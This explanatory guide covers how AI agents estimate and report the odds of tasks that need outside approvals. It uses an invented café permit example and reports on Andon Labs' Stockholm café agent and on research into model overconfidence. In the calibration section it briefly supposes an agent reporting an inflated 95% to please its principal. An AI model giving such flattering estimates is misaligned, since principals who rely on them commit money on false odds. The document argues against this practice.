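# How AI agents should estimate and report the odds of success when outsiders must approve

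## What a success estimate is, and what outside approval changes

A success estimate is a statement of how likely a task is to succeed, how long it will take and what it will cost, made early enough for someone to act on it. Contractors and lawyers routinely give such estimates, and AI agents need to as well. These agents are programs, built on language models, that can send emails, fill in forms and spend money with little supervision. Some of their tasks succeed only if an outsider agrees, such as a landlord, a licensing office or the maintainers of a software project, and the outsider may refuse even if the agent does everything right.

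In an invented case, a client asks an agent to open a small café with outdoor seating within 26 weeks. The client is the agent's *principal*, the person or organisation that gave the agent the task and will act on its estimate. Five things must succeed, and the agent estimates the chance of each.

| What must succeed | Who decides | Chance |
|---|---|---|
| Preparation: plans, forms, supplier quotes | The agent itself | 90% |
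| Consent to a café on the premises | The landlord | 90% |
| Change-of-use permit, since the premises used to be a shop | The planning office | 80% |
| Food registration | The food authority | 95% |
| Permit for tables on the pavement | The street authority | 75% |

The landlord and the three offices are *gatekeepers*, outside parties whose approval the task needs and whom neither the agent nor the principal controls. An *approval* is one gatekeeper's yes to one request, so this café needs four. The café and the percentages are invented. Each percentage is the chance that a step succeeds, however long it takes. Multiplying them as if the steps were independent gives about 46%.

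A real café in Stockholm is similar to this one. Andon Labs, which tests AI agents by letting them run actual businesses, signed the lease and put an agent named Mona in charge. According to PYMNTS's *Andon Labs Handed an AI a Café and Business Boomed*, the critical items on Mona's first task list included food registration, landlord approvals and a deadline for a $13,000 deposit.

### What the estimate has to name

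"Seventy per cent likely to work" means little until the principal knows what would count as working. Mona, an AI agent, was told to run a Stockholm café profitably. The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *The barista is human* (2026) recounts that Mona secured permits for food handling and outdoor seating, and the café took in more than $4,000 in its first fourteen days. Half a year later it still wasn't profitable. Tuutti (2026), in *Mona, the AI running a Stockholm café, still can't turn a profit*, reported fewer than ten purchases on most days, and on many of those days the language model cost at least as much to run as the café took in. A forecast that Mona would succeed was therefore right if success meant opening the café but wrong, as of November 2026, if it meant making a profit.

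So the agent should first name the outcome precisely, because the outcome also determines which approvals the task needs. *Checklist for starting a restaurant, cafe, food truck or other food service*, on the Swedish government's business site Verksamt, lists different steps for alcohol, music, an outdoor terrace, signs and rebuilding, so the permits depend on the plan. If the café in the invented task opens on time with no tables outside, whether it succeeded depends on how the task was described. FutureSearch's *Write Resolution Criteria That Hold Up*, a guide for people who put questions to forecasting software, recommends deciding which event counts and naming the document that would prove it. For the café, the proof could be the seating permit and the first day's till record.

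"Approved at some time" and "approved by week 26" have different chances. Suppose the seating permit has a 75% chance of being granted eventually, and 80% of permits that are eventually granted arrive before week 26. The chance of having it in time is then 0.75 × 0.8, or 60%. An agent that reports 75% hasn't answered the principal's question, and has left itself an excuse if the permit is late. *Forecasting tournaments*, which score predictions against events, exist partly to prevent that excuse. *Forecasting Tournaments* (2014) describes the "off-on-timing" defence, in which a forecaster whose event failed to occur insists that it "will happen eventually". It also notes that "might happen" can mean a probability as low as 10% or as high as 90%, which is a good reason to report a number.

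The estimate should account for the principal's budget because more money gives the principal more chances to succeed. With enough money, the principal can pay an architect to redraw the plans or keep paying rent through a second application. The chance of opening is therefore higher with no spending limit than within the budget, but only the chance within the budget is useful to a principal who can't spend more.

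The agent must also state what help its estimate assumes, because some steps need a human signature, a visit to the premises or proof of identity. According to Andon Labs' own account, quoted by Willison (2026), Mona could apply for outdoor seating through a police website because the site did not require BankID, the Swedish electronic identity. If it had, the application would have waited for a person. Suppose the café agent's 75% for the seating permit assumes that the principal will sign forms within two days. If the principal is travelling for a month, the figure no longer applies.

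A usable estimate for the café might be a 40% chance that it serves paying customers by the end of week 26, within the agreed budget and with permitted outdoor tables, provided the principal signs documents within two working days.

### How to tell a good estimate from a bad one

Once the event is clear, someone can check the forecast against it. The standard measure is the *Brier score*, which Brier (1950) proposed for weather forecasts in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*. In the form now common for yes-or-no events, an approval counts as 1 and a refusal as 0, and the score is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome. Lower is better. A forecast of 80% scores (1 − 0.8)² = 0.04 after an approval and (0 − 0.8)² = 0.64 after a refusal. Someone who answers 50% every time gets 0.25 whatever happens.

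Because the score squares each error, an agent can't improve its expected score by reporting a probability it doesn't believe. If it believes a permit has an 80% chance and reports 80%, its expected score is 0.8 × 0.04 + 0.2 × 0.64 = 0.16. If it reports 95% to please the principal, its expected score rises to about 0.18, which is worse.

A Brier score combines two qualities that a principal needs to consider separately. *Calibration* is agreement between stated probabilities and how often the events happen. For example, about 70% of the permits an agent gives a 70% chance should be granted. The most common calibration failure is *overconfidence*, which is the average predicted success rate minus the actual success rate, when that is positive. Tests of AI agents have often found it. An agent that gives each of ten permits an 80% chance and obtains six is overconfident by 20 percentage points.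 Its Brier score is 0.28, which is worse than if it had answered 50% every time.

*Discrimination* is the ability to give higher probabilities to the cases that succeed than to the cases that fail. An agent can be perfectly calibrated without it. Suppose a principal is considering twenty possible premises and can afford only one, and the planning office would grant a change-of-use permit for fourteen of them. An agent that says 70% for every address is perfectly calibrated, since fourteen of twenty is 70%, but its estimates don't help the principal choose. Another agent says 90% for ten addresses, nine of which would get the permit, and 50% for the other ten, five of which would. It is also perfectly calibrated, but a principal who picks at random from its 90% group has a 90% chance of getting the permit instead of 70%.

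The Brier score registers the difference, at 0.21 for the first agent and 0.17 for the second. Resin (2026), in *Calibration in Context*, sets out the arithmetic behind such gaps:

Brier score = miscalibration − discrimination + uncertainty

Uncertainty here is the score of a forecaster who always states the overall success rate. In this case, that score is 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21. The agent that gives the same estimate for every address has zero miscalibration and zero discrimination, so it also scores 0.21. The other agent also has zero miscalibration, but its discrimination is 0.04.

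Optimizing for calibration alone can make forecasts much less accurate. Resin re-examined a method for correcting the probabilities that image-recognition models assign, using pictures in 100 categories. The correction cut average miscalibration by more than 90%. But it also more than doubled the Brier score, where lower is better, and the share of pictures the models labelled correctly fell from 77.5% to 48.3%. Image recognition is very different from predicting permit decisions, but the same arithmetic applies to any yes-or-no forecast.

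Language models show the same split. *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models* (2026) compared three ways of reading a model's confidence and found calibration errors too close to tell apart, between 0.036 and 0.043. But the signal based on consensus in the model's behaviour had more than twice the discrimination of the model's stated confidence. The three signals did not cover identical sets of questions, which weakens the comparison somewhat. For agents, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, had 15 models rate their own confidence after finishing tasks in web research and simulated customer service, none of which required a real outsider's approval. Calibration improved noticeably in the recent models. Discrimination generally improved in customer service but not in web research, where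 some of the newest models did worse than older ones.

An agent can also rank cases well but give poorly calibrated probabilities. In *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?* (2026), GPT-5.6-sol and Claude Opus 5 judged whether scientific evidence supported a hypothesis. Both ranked the cases clearly better than chance, placing a supported hypothesis above an unsupported one about three times in four. But their probabilities were too low, and their Brier scores were not significantly better than those of a forecaster who knew only the overall rate. A principal could still use such an agent to choose between premises, since the ranking is informative, but not to decide whether to open a café at all, because that decision depends on the probability itself. Poor calibration is easier to repair than poor ranking, because a correction fitted to past results can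 move all the probabilities up or down but cannot put the cases in a better order.

### What changes when someone else decides

On an ordinary coding task, the result depends mostly on the agent's own effort and skill. The agent runs the tests, reads the error and tries again, and by the end it usually has good evidence of whether the code works. Preparation for the café is similar, but the four approvals also depend on other people's decisions. A careful application raises the chance of approval, sometimes by a lot, but the street authority may find the pavement too narrow and the landlord may prefer a shoe shop. After the agent sends the form, more effort may change nothing.

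It also has to wait for the answer, so it builds a track record slowly. According to *The Forecasting Proficiency Test*, a human forecaster needs on the order of 100 separate questions before anyone can reliably tell skill from luck. If that figure carries over to agents, an agent that seeks four approvals per café would need 25 cafés. At 26 weeks each, one after another, those would take twelve and a half years. Running many projects side by side would shorten that, but a coding agent can collect a hundred outcomes in an afternoon.

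The agent also knows only part of the rule by which the gatekeeper decides. A planning office publishes criteria, but an official has to apply them and interpret words like "suitable". A landlord may have no rule at all. The agent may also lack facts that are obvious to the gatekeeper. Mona's first seating application included a sketch that the agent had generated without having seen the street outside, and the police sent it back for revision.

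In that case a second attempt succeeded, but an agent cannot count on getting one. A new application may mean a new fee and a new place in the queue, and a landlord who has let the premises to someone else will not reconsider. Retries also take up other people's time. Willison objected to the Stockholm experiment because the officials and suppliers dealing with Mona's mistakes had never agreed to take part.

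Scarce retries also make the estimate harder to produce. Rabanser and colleagues could run every task five times under identical conditions and count the successes. Nobody can make the same request to the same landlord five times, each as if it were the first, and count the approvals. The 90% in the café example therefore has to come from other evidence, such as the results of similar requests by other tenants.

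### What a wrong estimate costs

The principal usually has to spend money before the gatekeepers have decided. Andon Labs had signed its lease before Mona began work, the deposit fell due while approvals were still outstanding, and within days the agent was advertising for baristas. In the invented case, rent may be due from the day the lease is signed, whether or not the planning office ever gives approval, and staff hired for an opening in week 24 will expect wages from that week.

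Suppose signing the lease puts €40,000 at risk, and a café that opens on time is worth €40,000 to the principal after all costs. Signing then makes sense if the chance of success is above 50%. The agent looks only at the least certain approval and reports 75%, so the principal signs, expecting to gain €20,000 on average. If the true chance is 46%, the principal instead faces an average loss of €3,200 and a 54% chance of losing the full €40,000.

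Estimates that are too low also cost money, though the loss is harder to see. A principal who hears 30% when the true chance is 60% turns down a venture worth €8,000 on average. Because the principal never applies, no gatekeeper gives an answer, and the mistake never shows up in the agent's record.

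## How well AI models predict their own success and other people's decisions

The café agent's table contains two kinds of forecast. The 90% for preparation is about the agent's own work, while the figures for the landlord and the three offices are about other people's decisions. Researchers have tested AI models on both kinds, almost always separately. Models' estimates of their own success are usually far too high. On public events such as elections and company results, the best AI forecasting systems now do about as well as expert human forecasters. The principal can't tell from either finding whether to trust the agent's 80% for the change-of-use permit, because hardly anyone has tested AI forecasts on permits.

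### Predicting the agent's own success

Most of the evidence comes from coding, where automated tests quickly show whether the work succeeded. *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (Kaddour, Patel and colleagues, 2026) tested three models on 100 tasks from SWE-bench Pro, a set of demanding software changes that average 107 lines across four files. For each attempt, other agents running on the same model estimated the chance of success. Some made their estimate before the work began, after reading the code but without running it. Others looked at the work when it was a quarter, half or three-quarters done. Two more groups reviewed the finished code, one of them with instructions to look for bugs first.

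| Model | Actual success | Estimate before the work | A quarter done | Three-quarters done | Finished | Finished, after looking for bugs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 35% | 70% | 67% | 47% | 73% | 61% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 22% | 99% | 87% | 67% | 77% | 62% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 27% | 64% | 58% | 17% | 61% | 47% |

Reviewers running on GPT-5.2-Codex gave that model's finished work a 73% chance of passing on average, but 35% of it passed. All three models had Brier scores above 0.25 both before and after the work, which is worse than the 0.25 a principal would have scored by estimating 50% for every task.

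The models were also weak at ranking tasks by their chance of success. Their estimates before the work rated a successful task above a failed one 53% to 64% of the time, depending on the model, compared with 50% for guessing. Reviewers who saw the finished code did slightly worse, at 51% to 58%. With only 100 tasks, that difference could be due to chance, but it appeared in all three models. Kaddour and colleagues suspect that plausible-looking code reassures the reviewer. In one case where the code failed, an agent that had seen only the task estimated a 45% chance of success, because the programmer would need to know an exact setting name in the Chromium browser. The reviewer of the finished code found the logic sound and estimated 82%.

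Confidence usually fell as the work went on, but it fell about as much on the tasks that succeeded as on the tasks that failed. The averages for the two groups stayed within five percentage points of each other, so the drop would be little help to a principal deciding whether to stop a job early. With three-quarters of the work done, the average estimate for Claude Opus 4.5 was 17%, though 27% of the attempts succeeded. Reviewers running on the same model then gave the finished work a 61% chance of success, so the estimate a principal received would have depended heavily on when they asked.

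Asking reviewers to look for flaws improved their estimates. One task required a new search identifier to appear in a library catalogue's results. An ordinary reviewer saw a tidy one-line addition and gave it an 85% chance of working. A reviewer told to find problems traced the data further, noticed that a later function would drop the new field, and gave it 25%. The code failed. On average, looking for bugs lowered the estimates by 12 to 15 points, at a little over twice the cost per review. Part of the improvement came from general pessimism. GPT-5.2-Codex lowered its estimates equally for good and bad code, and a statistical recalibration fitted to past outcomes corrected its figures better than the new instructions did. The other two models lowered their estimates more for bad code, which would mean they had become better at telling it from good code, but the sample is too small to be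 sure. The café agent's principal could copy the method by asking what would make the planning office refuse the application before asking for a percentage. Nobody has shown that the method works outside code, but it is easy to try.

All these tasks were hard, and an agent that fails most of the time has more room to be overconfident than underconfident. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (Barkan, Black and Sourbut, 2025) tested a wider range of tasks and models. In the first experiment, models from the Llama, GPT and Claude families predicted their success on 1,140 short Python tasks. Every model overestimated its success rate, though most did better than chance at ranking the tasks by how likely they were to succeed. More capable models gave better estimates only in the Claude family.

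In their next experiment, a model was offered nine contracts, one after another, each for a coding task. It earned $1 if it accepted and succeeded, lost $1 if it accepted and failed, and got nothing if it declined. Accepting therefore made sense when the chance of success was above 50%, as in the principal's decision about the café lease. The researchers picked tasks so that each model had a 50% chance of being able to do the next one, and told it the result of every contract it accepted.

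Across 512 such sequences, every model kept predicting more than 50% success, but some became more cautious. By the fifth contract, Claude Sonnet 3.5 was accepting only about half of the offers, and its profits rose. It had become warier of accepting contracts in general, but no better at recognising which tasks it would fail. GPT-4.1 barely changed its behaviour and made almost no profit. Barkan and colleagues found that the models' choices were roughly rational given their own estimates, so the losses came from errors in those estimates.

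In the last experiment, ten models worked through 499 longer software repairs and gave a new estimate after every tool call, such as running a command or opening a file. All the Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident as they worked, and only GPT-4o became much less so, although the researchers had expected the estimates to improve as the models got to know the task. Four of the ten models ranked the tasks significantly better after finishing than they had at the first step. Models that reason at length before answering did no better than the others. In Kaddour and colleagues' tests, by contrast, Claude's confidence fell during the work. The models and tasks differed, but together the results give a principal little reason to treat a change in an agent's confidence halfway through a job as a sign of how the job will turn out.

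These models are now old, and newer results show both smaller and larger gaps. *Blind Spots* (Suvarna, Desai and Elgohary, 2026) tested three models on terminal tasks, in which an agent types commands to set up servers, process data or repair software. Each model estimated its chance of success from the task description alone, and the researchers compared the estimates with the results of repeated attempts, up to 32 per task. GLM-5.2, a large model with openly available weights, was overconfident by 13 percentage points on one set of tasks and 15 on a harder set. Tmax-9B, a much smaller model, was overconfident by 22 and 24 points, and Qwen3.5-9B, equally small, by 38 and 41. On one task that involved user authentication, GLM-5.2 and Qwen3.5-9B both predicted 88%, but GLM-5.2 succeeded in 26 of 32 attempts (81%) and Qwen3.5-9B in none. The principal therefore needs to know the track record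 of the model that produced an estimate to judge how far to trust it.

All three models predicted less success on the harder set, but they didn't lower their predictions enough. This suggests that some of their apparent optimism comes from adjusting too little for difficulty, in which case a model could also be too pessimistic about easy tasks. GPT-5.6-sol and Claude Opus 5 were too pessimistic when they judged scientific evidence (see the previous section), and so were the forecasts of cancer trials discussed below. A principal therefore can't correct every estimate by subtracting a fixed number of points.

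*Beyond Confidence* (2026), a comparison of 12 models on 38 tasks, found that a model's ratings of the effort a task would take and of its own ability predicted correct answers better than its stated confidence did, especially on harder tasks. Training can also make stated confidence more accurate. In *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*, Hathidara (2026) rewarded a small agent in a simulated environment for step-by-step confidence that matched the final outcome. The average gap between its stated confidence and its actual success rate fell from 42 percentage points to below 12. The agent learned to recognise from its first step which tasks it would fail, but had much more trouble telling a good attempt from a bad one at the same task. The training used 2,880 attempts with known results, far more than an agent that applies for permits could collect.

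In the café example, these findings apply to the agent's 90% estimate for preparation. The size of the error may be quite different here, because filling in planning forms is not a terminal task. But with the odds for the landlord and the offices unchanged, the chance that all five steps succeed would fall from 46% to about 40% if the agent's estimate were 13 points too high, and to about 25% if it were 41 points too high.

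### Forecasting what other people decide

A typical question in a forecasting tournament is whether a company will file for a stock-market listing by a certain date. The usual human standard is the *superforecaster*, a person with an unusually accurate record on such questions.

The Forecasting Research Institute runs ForecastBench, which compares AI systems with superforecasters. Half of its questions come from data series, such as share prices, and half from prediction platforms. According to the institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*, published in July 2026, several AI systems had become statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. The leading system, from Cassi AI, was also the first to rank above the superforecasters' median forecast on questions from prediction platforms. These questions often concern one-off events and need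 more judgement than extending a data series.

"Indistinguishable" is a weaker claim than "equal" because a test with few questions may miss a real difference. The institute says that the results fit parity better than an AI lead, and that it last collected superforecasters' predictions in 2024. It therefore has to estimate how they would have done on later questions, and that estimate becomes less reliable with time. It has announced a new round of human forecasts for autumn 2026.

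A tournament with fresh human forecasts had a similar result. Metaculus, a forecasting platform, ran its FutureEval tournament for 173 AI forecasting programs, or bots, from January to April 2026. Ten professional human forecasters answered 99 of the same questions, and the bots could not see their forecasts. Metaculus combined the best bots' answers into a team forecast and did the same for the professionals. The bot team's average score relative to the professionals was −1.25 (95% confidence interval −4.87 to 2.37), where zero means equal accuracy and a negative score means the bots did worse. In the second quarter of 2025, the score was −20.03, with an interval entirely below zero.

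That is a large improvement, but nine of the ten professionals individually beat every bot. The bot team was also a little further behind on yes-or-no questions, such as whether a permit will be approved. It scored −2.51 on these, though there were only 63 of them.

The bots that did well also did more than put a question to a language model. Metaculus enters many bots of its own, which combine a well-known model with a standard prompt and usually a news search. In spring 2026, for the first time, none of them reached the top ten, and only one reached the top twenty. The winning bot, according to its developer, runs several research processes at once and combines multiple forecasts. After the previous tournament, in autumn 2025, Metaculus surveyed 39 developers and concluded that once everyone uses a leading model, the system built around it makes much more difference. *The AI Superforecasters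 Are Here*, the July 2026 Astral Codex Ten blog post that prompted the institute's announcement, also treats purpose-built systems separately from ordinary models, which it puts well short of the professionals as of May 2026. A café agent that stops mid-task to give a percentage is more like Metaculus's own bots than like the winner.

### The market-price objection

Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions, disputed the claim of parity in *Not So Fast*, also from July 2026. It pointed out that the human forecasts on ForecastBench were collected on a single occasion two years earlier, when the superforecasters worked largely alone and had little chance to update. Superforecasters normally discuss questions in teams and revise their answers, and teams tend to do better. The company also thought that many of the questions were unlike those decision-makers bring to it.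 These are fair criticisms of the comparison between people and machines, but another of the company's objections matters far more to a principal with a permit application.

For questions taken from prediction platforms, ForecastBench includes the market price or crowd forecast in the prompt. On a prediction market, people trade contracts that pay out if an event happens, so a price of 36 cents on the dollar suggests a probability of about 36%. Good Judgment noted that GPT-4.5's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with the prices it received, where 1 would be a perfect match. A system could therefore score well by repeating the price. An agent predicting whether a particular café will be allowed to put tables on the pavement has no market price to repeat.

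The company also described a *Financial Times* test on forecasting the US Federal Reserve's interest-rate decisions. An official body makes these decisions, so they are more like permit decisions than most forecasting questions are. The AI system only matched the market and, according to its explanations, relied heavily on market-based trackers. An agent forecasting a planning decision would have no comparable source to consult.

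*The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026), a reanalysis by a pseudonymous author, measured how much seeing the market price improves models' forecasts. ForecastBench runs its own baseline models twice on identical questions, once with the price and once without. Higher scores on its index are better, and always answering 50% scores 50. The baseline models scored 51.5 without the price, barely better than always answering 50%. With the price, they scored 68.1, less than the 70.93 they would have earned by submitting it unchanged. Those three results correspond to Brier scores of about 0.24, 0.10 and 0.08, where lower is better.

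The same analysis partly answers Good Judgment's objection. The superforecasters also had the prices, and some mentioned them in their reasoning, so the comparison was fair in this respect. Cassi AI's system scored 5.67 points above the line for pure copying and the superforecasters 4.67 above it, which suggests that both added something of their own. But of the 527 entries Dominus tested, 442 did significantly worse than the price, and none beat it once the analysis allowed for the number of tests. The Forecasting Research Institute told Dominus that it judges tournament entries against a more recent market price because they have tools that its baseline models lack.

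That difference in tools also makes the 51.5 a weaker guide to the café's case. A system that can look up the planning office's past decisions might do much better than a baseline model that isn't given a market price. The bots in FutureEval could not copy the professionals, which is some reassurance, but for many questions they could have looked for a market price elsewhere. Neither tournament measured how well a strong system forecasts an obscure local decision on which nobody has published odds.

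### Tests on approvals and similar decisions

The closest tests involve drug regulators, software projects and city budgets, and none measures how well calibrated forecasts are for ordinary local permits. *PermitGPT* (2026) presents a tool that identifies which permits a building project needs but does not estimate how likely the city is to grant them. The paper leaves checks on accuracy and on real cases to later work.

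Toulouse and Wrocław let residents propose public projects and vote on which ones the city should fund. *Leveraging LLMs for Privacy-Aware Predictions in Participatory Budgeting* (Zambrano, Contet and colleagues, 2025) tested whether GPT-4 Turbo could use a project's description, cost and district to predict how many votes it would get. The model's predictions matched the real votes only when it also had the results of the city's previous vote. With those results, it did better than two conventional statistical methods. The model is old, and voters are not planning officials, but the result suggests that an agent should look for a gatekeeper's past decisions before it estimates the odds of approval. The study evaluated predicted vote counts and rankings, so it doesn't show whether events that a model gives an 80% chance happen about 80% of the time.

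Other researchers have tried to predict more formal outside approvals. *Enhancement Report Approval Prediction* (2025) compares language models at predicting whether a software project will approve a request for a new feature. In *Use Artificial Intelligence to Predict Regulatory Approval*, a 2026 conference abstract, GPT-4.1-mini and GPT-5-mini used the published results of 208 cancer drug trials to predict whether the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had approved the drug. All the trials began between 1990 and early 2021, so the models' training data may include many of the decisions, and a high score could come from memory.

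Fezzi (2026), in *Leakage, Recall and the Limits of Temporal Holdouts*, shows how serious that problem is and gives calibration figures for four models in use in late 2026: OpenAI's GPT-5.5, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash and Google's Gemini 3.6 Flash. The models forecast whether 675 late-stage cancer trials would run to completion or stop early. Completion depends heavily on other people, although it is not an approval. Poor or hopeless results were the reported reason for only 16% of the stopped trials in the wider data set, compared with 28% for trouble finding patients and 17% for business or funding reasons.

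All four models were underconfident, with average forecasts between 66% and 71% when 75% of the trials finished. Three of them still had much better Brier scores than a forecaster who always gave the completion rate of earlier trials. DeepSeek did worse than that forecaster because it answered either 0% or 100% for 85% of the trials.

But the models had already memorized many of the trials. Fezzi gave them only the design of each trial, without its name or number, and asked which trial it was. They returned the exact eight-digit registry number for between 43% and 69% of the trials. However, 30% of the trials that Claude recalled as stopped had actually finished, as had 53% of those that DeepSeek recalled as stopped. These errors may explain some of the underconfidence.

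A cleaner test used 136 trials whose final status appeared in the registry only after GPT-5.5's training data ended. Claude ranked a completed trial above a stopped one 90% of the time on the original trials, with a field that hinted at the outcome removed, and 72% of the time on the newer ones. GPT-5.5 fell from 84% to 65%, and the other two models were no longer clearly better than chance. Memory may not explain the whole drop, because the newer trials may also have been harder to predict. Even so, 72% is probably a better guide than 90% to how well such a model predicts decisions that haven't been made yet. The calibration figures may also make the models look better than they are, because they come from the original trials.

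If a planning office publishes its decisions, an agent tested on past permit applications may likewise find the answers on the web or remember them from its training data. Only applications still undecided when the agent makes its forecast give a safe test.

### Whether a separate forecaster would do better

These results are a reasonable but weak argument for having the acting agent prepare the application and a separate forecasting system estimate whether the gatekeeper will approve it. The best forecasting systems come close to human experts, while agents that judge their own work are often far too optimistic. However, the forecasting systems answered questions about public events, often with market prices available, and the agents answered questions about code, so the difference in accuracy could come from the questions.

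Using a separate agent to estimate success does little by itself to reduce overconfidence. In Kaddour and colleagues' experiment, the agents that made the estimates were separate from the agents that wrote the code but ran on the same model, and they were still badly overconfident. Kaddour and colleagues also had different models assess each other's code on 25 tasks. The estimates were still too high, though the models did not consistently favour their own code. GPT-5.2-Codex's estimates of the chance of success averaged 74% for its own code and 51% for Gemini's, while Gemini's averaged 72% for its own code and 91% for GPT's. Agreement between models was not a reliable sign of accuracy either. Before the work began, the three models agreed on whether a task would pass or fail in 87% of cases, but only 13% of those shared predictions were correct.

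Good forecasting systems probably differ from others in their procedure. *Evolving with Open Worlds* (2026) works through a September 2026 example in which a forecasting system had to predict whether the FDA would announce approval of a drug for a rare bone disease by a Friday evening. The system started from the agency's recent approval rate of about 85%, then lowered its estimate to 62% after looking at the evidence for this particular drug. It gave a refusal a 34% chance and a delay a 4% chance.

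The system then adjusted for the lack of any announcement. Companies usually publish good news at once, so silence was slightly less likely if the agency had already approved the drug (85%) than if it had refused it (95%). This lowered the estimated chance of approval to 59%. The system put the chance that an approval would become public by the deadline at 93%. Multiplying the two gives about a 55% chance of an approval announced in time.

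One forecast can't show whether the system is well calibrated, but a principal could inspect each step of this one and dispute the 85% or the 93% separately. If an agent reports "80%, the application looks strong", the principal has nothing to check. The procedure also starts with what the agency usually does, whereas an agent that has just written an application is likely to start with how good the application is.

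The acting agent has the advantage of detailed information about the case. This includes the landlord's emails, the fact that the pavement is narrower at one end, and the fact that an official asked twice about the extractor fan. A forecaster without those details would miss reasons that might decide the application. The agent should therefore give the forecaster the whole file, including the unfavourable parts, but withhold its own estimate and its arguments that the application is sound. The main reason to withhold them is that Kaddour and colleagues suspect, but have not shown, that a plausible solution reassures the reviewer.

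The principal can also ask for the two kinds of estimate in different ways. The best evidence for an estimate about preparation is the agent's own record on similar paperwork, and without one the principal should treat the 90% as a hopeful guess. A forecaster with access to past decisions would probably predict better what the landlord and the three offices will decide, but this hasn't been proven. Settling it would require giving an acting agent and a separate forecaster the same file on the same day, for a hundred or more undecided applications, and comparing their Brier scores once the decisions arrived. There seems to be no published experiment of that kind.

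## Listing every approval the task needs

Neither the acting agent nor a separate forecaster can estimate the chance of an approval that neither has thought of. When the agent multiplies the chances of the steps on its list, it in effect gives every step it left out a 100% chance. Suppose the café's extractor fan needs its own building permit, which has an 85% chance, and nobody has noticed. The agent reports 46%. Even if all five of its percentages are right, the true figure is 0.46 × 0.85, or about 39%, so its estimate is seven points too high.

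### Working backwards from opening day

The agent should start from the outcome it agreed with the principal, which is to serve paying customers by the end of week 26, within the budget and with permitted tables outside. It can then ask who could lawfully prevent each part. Serving food involves the food authority, doing so in a former shop involves the landlord and the planning office, and putting tables outside involves the street authority. For each gatekeeper, the agent asks what the application must contain and whether anyone else has to agree before it can supply that. It can stop when it or the principal can do all the remaining steps without anyone's permission.

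Working backwards helps because the agent will find some requirements only by examining others. For example, a business applying for an alcohol licence in Malmö needs an authorised signatory, a receipt for a fee of 10,000 kronor and a certificate of incorporation, according to Malmö stad, the city government. The company therefore has to be on the national register before it can apply. Malmö stad also won't grant a licence until any earlier licence for the same premises has ended. If the previous tenant never gave theirs up, the new café has to wait for that tenant, who doesn't appear on any official list of permits.

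For each approval, the agent should record:

- who decides, and whom they must consult
- the rule they apply, and where the agent found it
- what the applicant must file, and who may file it
- what must happen first
- how long a decision usually takes
- whether the applicant can appeal against a refusal or apply again

In Sweden, the police issue permits for café tables on the pavement, but the city can block them. Stockholm's police send each application to the city's traffic office, which considers traffic, cleaning and the environment. Stockholms stad (2019) explains in its advice for building projects that the police may not issue the permit if the office objects. Trafikkontoret, the traffic office, calls this power a veto. An agent that lists only "police" might therefore study the wrong office's past decisions. If it lists both, its figure for the police should be the chance of a permit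 once the city has agreed, so that it doesn't count the risk of the city's objection twice.

Stockholms stad can also attach conditions to its consent. For example, permit holders must clear snow and ice for two metres around their tables. A café that stops trading must remove everything and have its permit withdrawn, so tables left outside by a previous tenant don't prove that the new tenant may use the space.

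The paperwork also has requirements. Sundsvalls kommun, a municipality in northern Sweden, requires a drawing with measurements and a new application every year. The police form, Polisen's *Ansökan om tillstånd för användande av offentlig plats*, requires a company to give a responsible person's name and identity number. The police start work only after the applicant has paid the fee, so an agent that sends the form but misses the payment slip could wait weeks without the police starting on the application.

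*Riktlinjer för uteserveringar*, from Umeå kommun, another northern municipality, advises cafés to apply about three months before they want to open their outdoor seating. That is about half of the invented café's 26 weeks. A first permit there covers only one season, so the agent should also record when each approval expires. A handbook from SKR, the association of Swedish municipalities and regions, treats appeals against the police decision separately from appeals against the municipality's opinion, so the agent would need to check both routes for appealing a refusal. Practice also differs between towns, and some of these documents are years old, so the agent should confirm every entry with the offices responsible for the café's street.

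### Fixed conditions and judgement

Some gatekeepers must approve anyone who meets fixed conditions, while others judge each case. In Finland, a restaurant or café owner notifies the local food authority at least four weeks before opening, but a state agency has to grant the alcohol permit, according to *Starting a Restaurant or Café*, a guide from the business advisory service VASEK. The main risk with a notification is that the owner sends it late or leaves something out, and the agent can reduce that risk by checking its own work. A permit that depends on judgement may be refused even if the application is complete.

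An agent can't determine a document's type from its name alone, so it should consider the grounds on which the gatekeeper could refuse. In the invented café example, food registration is nearly automatic once the kitchen meets the rules, which is why its estimated chance of approval is 95%. The planning office has more discretion, and the landlord can refuse for any reason the lease and the law allow.

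It can be unclear how far an outsider's power to block a task extends. *Domstol* (Engstrand, 2026) describes a Swedish case in which a landlord opposed a tenant's application to serve alcohol. The lower court thought the landlord's opposition mattered. The appeal court disagreed and let the tenant's approval stand, because the lease was for a restaurant and the court considered restaurants and alcohol closely connected. Because courts can disagree about whether a landlord's consent is necessary, an agent shouldn't take the landlord off the list based on its own reading of a lease. It should mark the consent as possibly required and suggest that the principal ask a lawyer.

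### Required and optional approvals

An approval is required if the agreed outcome can't happen without it. The café's seating permit is required because the principal asked for tables outside. If the principal accepted an opening without them, the permit would be optional and the chance of success would rise from 46% to about 62%. The agent can point this out, but it mustn't drop the tables from the goal on its own to get a better number.

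An alcohol licence is optional for this café, so the agent leaves it out of the calculation. It would become required if the café could pay its rent only by selling wine in the evenings and the principal had made that part of the goal. The agent should still record optional approvals, partly because applying for one may affect another approval. For example, a planning office might assess the café differently if it would also operate as a bar.

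The agent should also check any plan that seems to avoid an approval. In Stockholm, for example, moving the tables onto private land in front of the building may still require the street authority's approval. Stockholms stad treats land outside a building as a public place if the public has or has had access to it, whoever owns it.

### Mona's applications in Stockholm

Andon Labs had already put an AI agent in charge of a shop in San Francisco. In *Andon Labs deploys AI agent to autonomously run a café in Stockholm*, lukaspetersson wrote that the company opened the Stockholm café to see what would happen if it repeated the experiment and "add[ed] European bureaucracy". According to the Associated Press, the company gave Mona the lease and told it to try to make a profit, be friendly, work out the operational details itself and ask for new tools if necessary.

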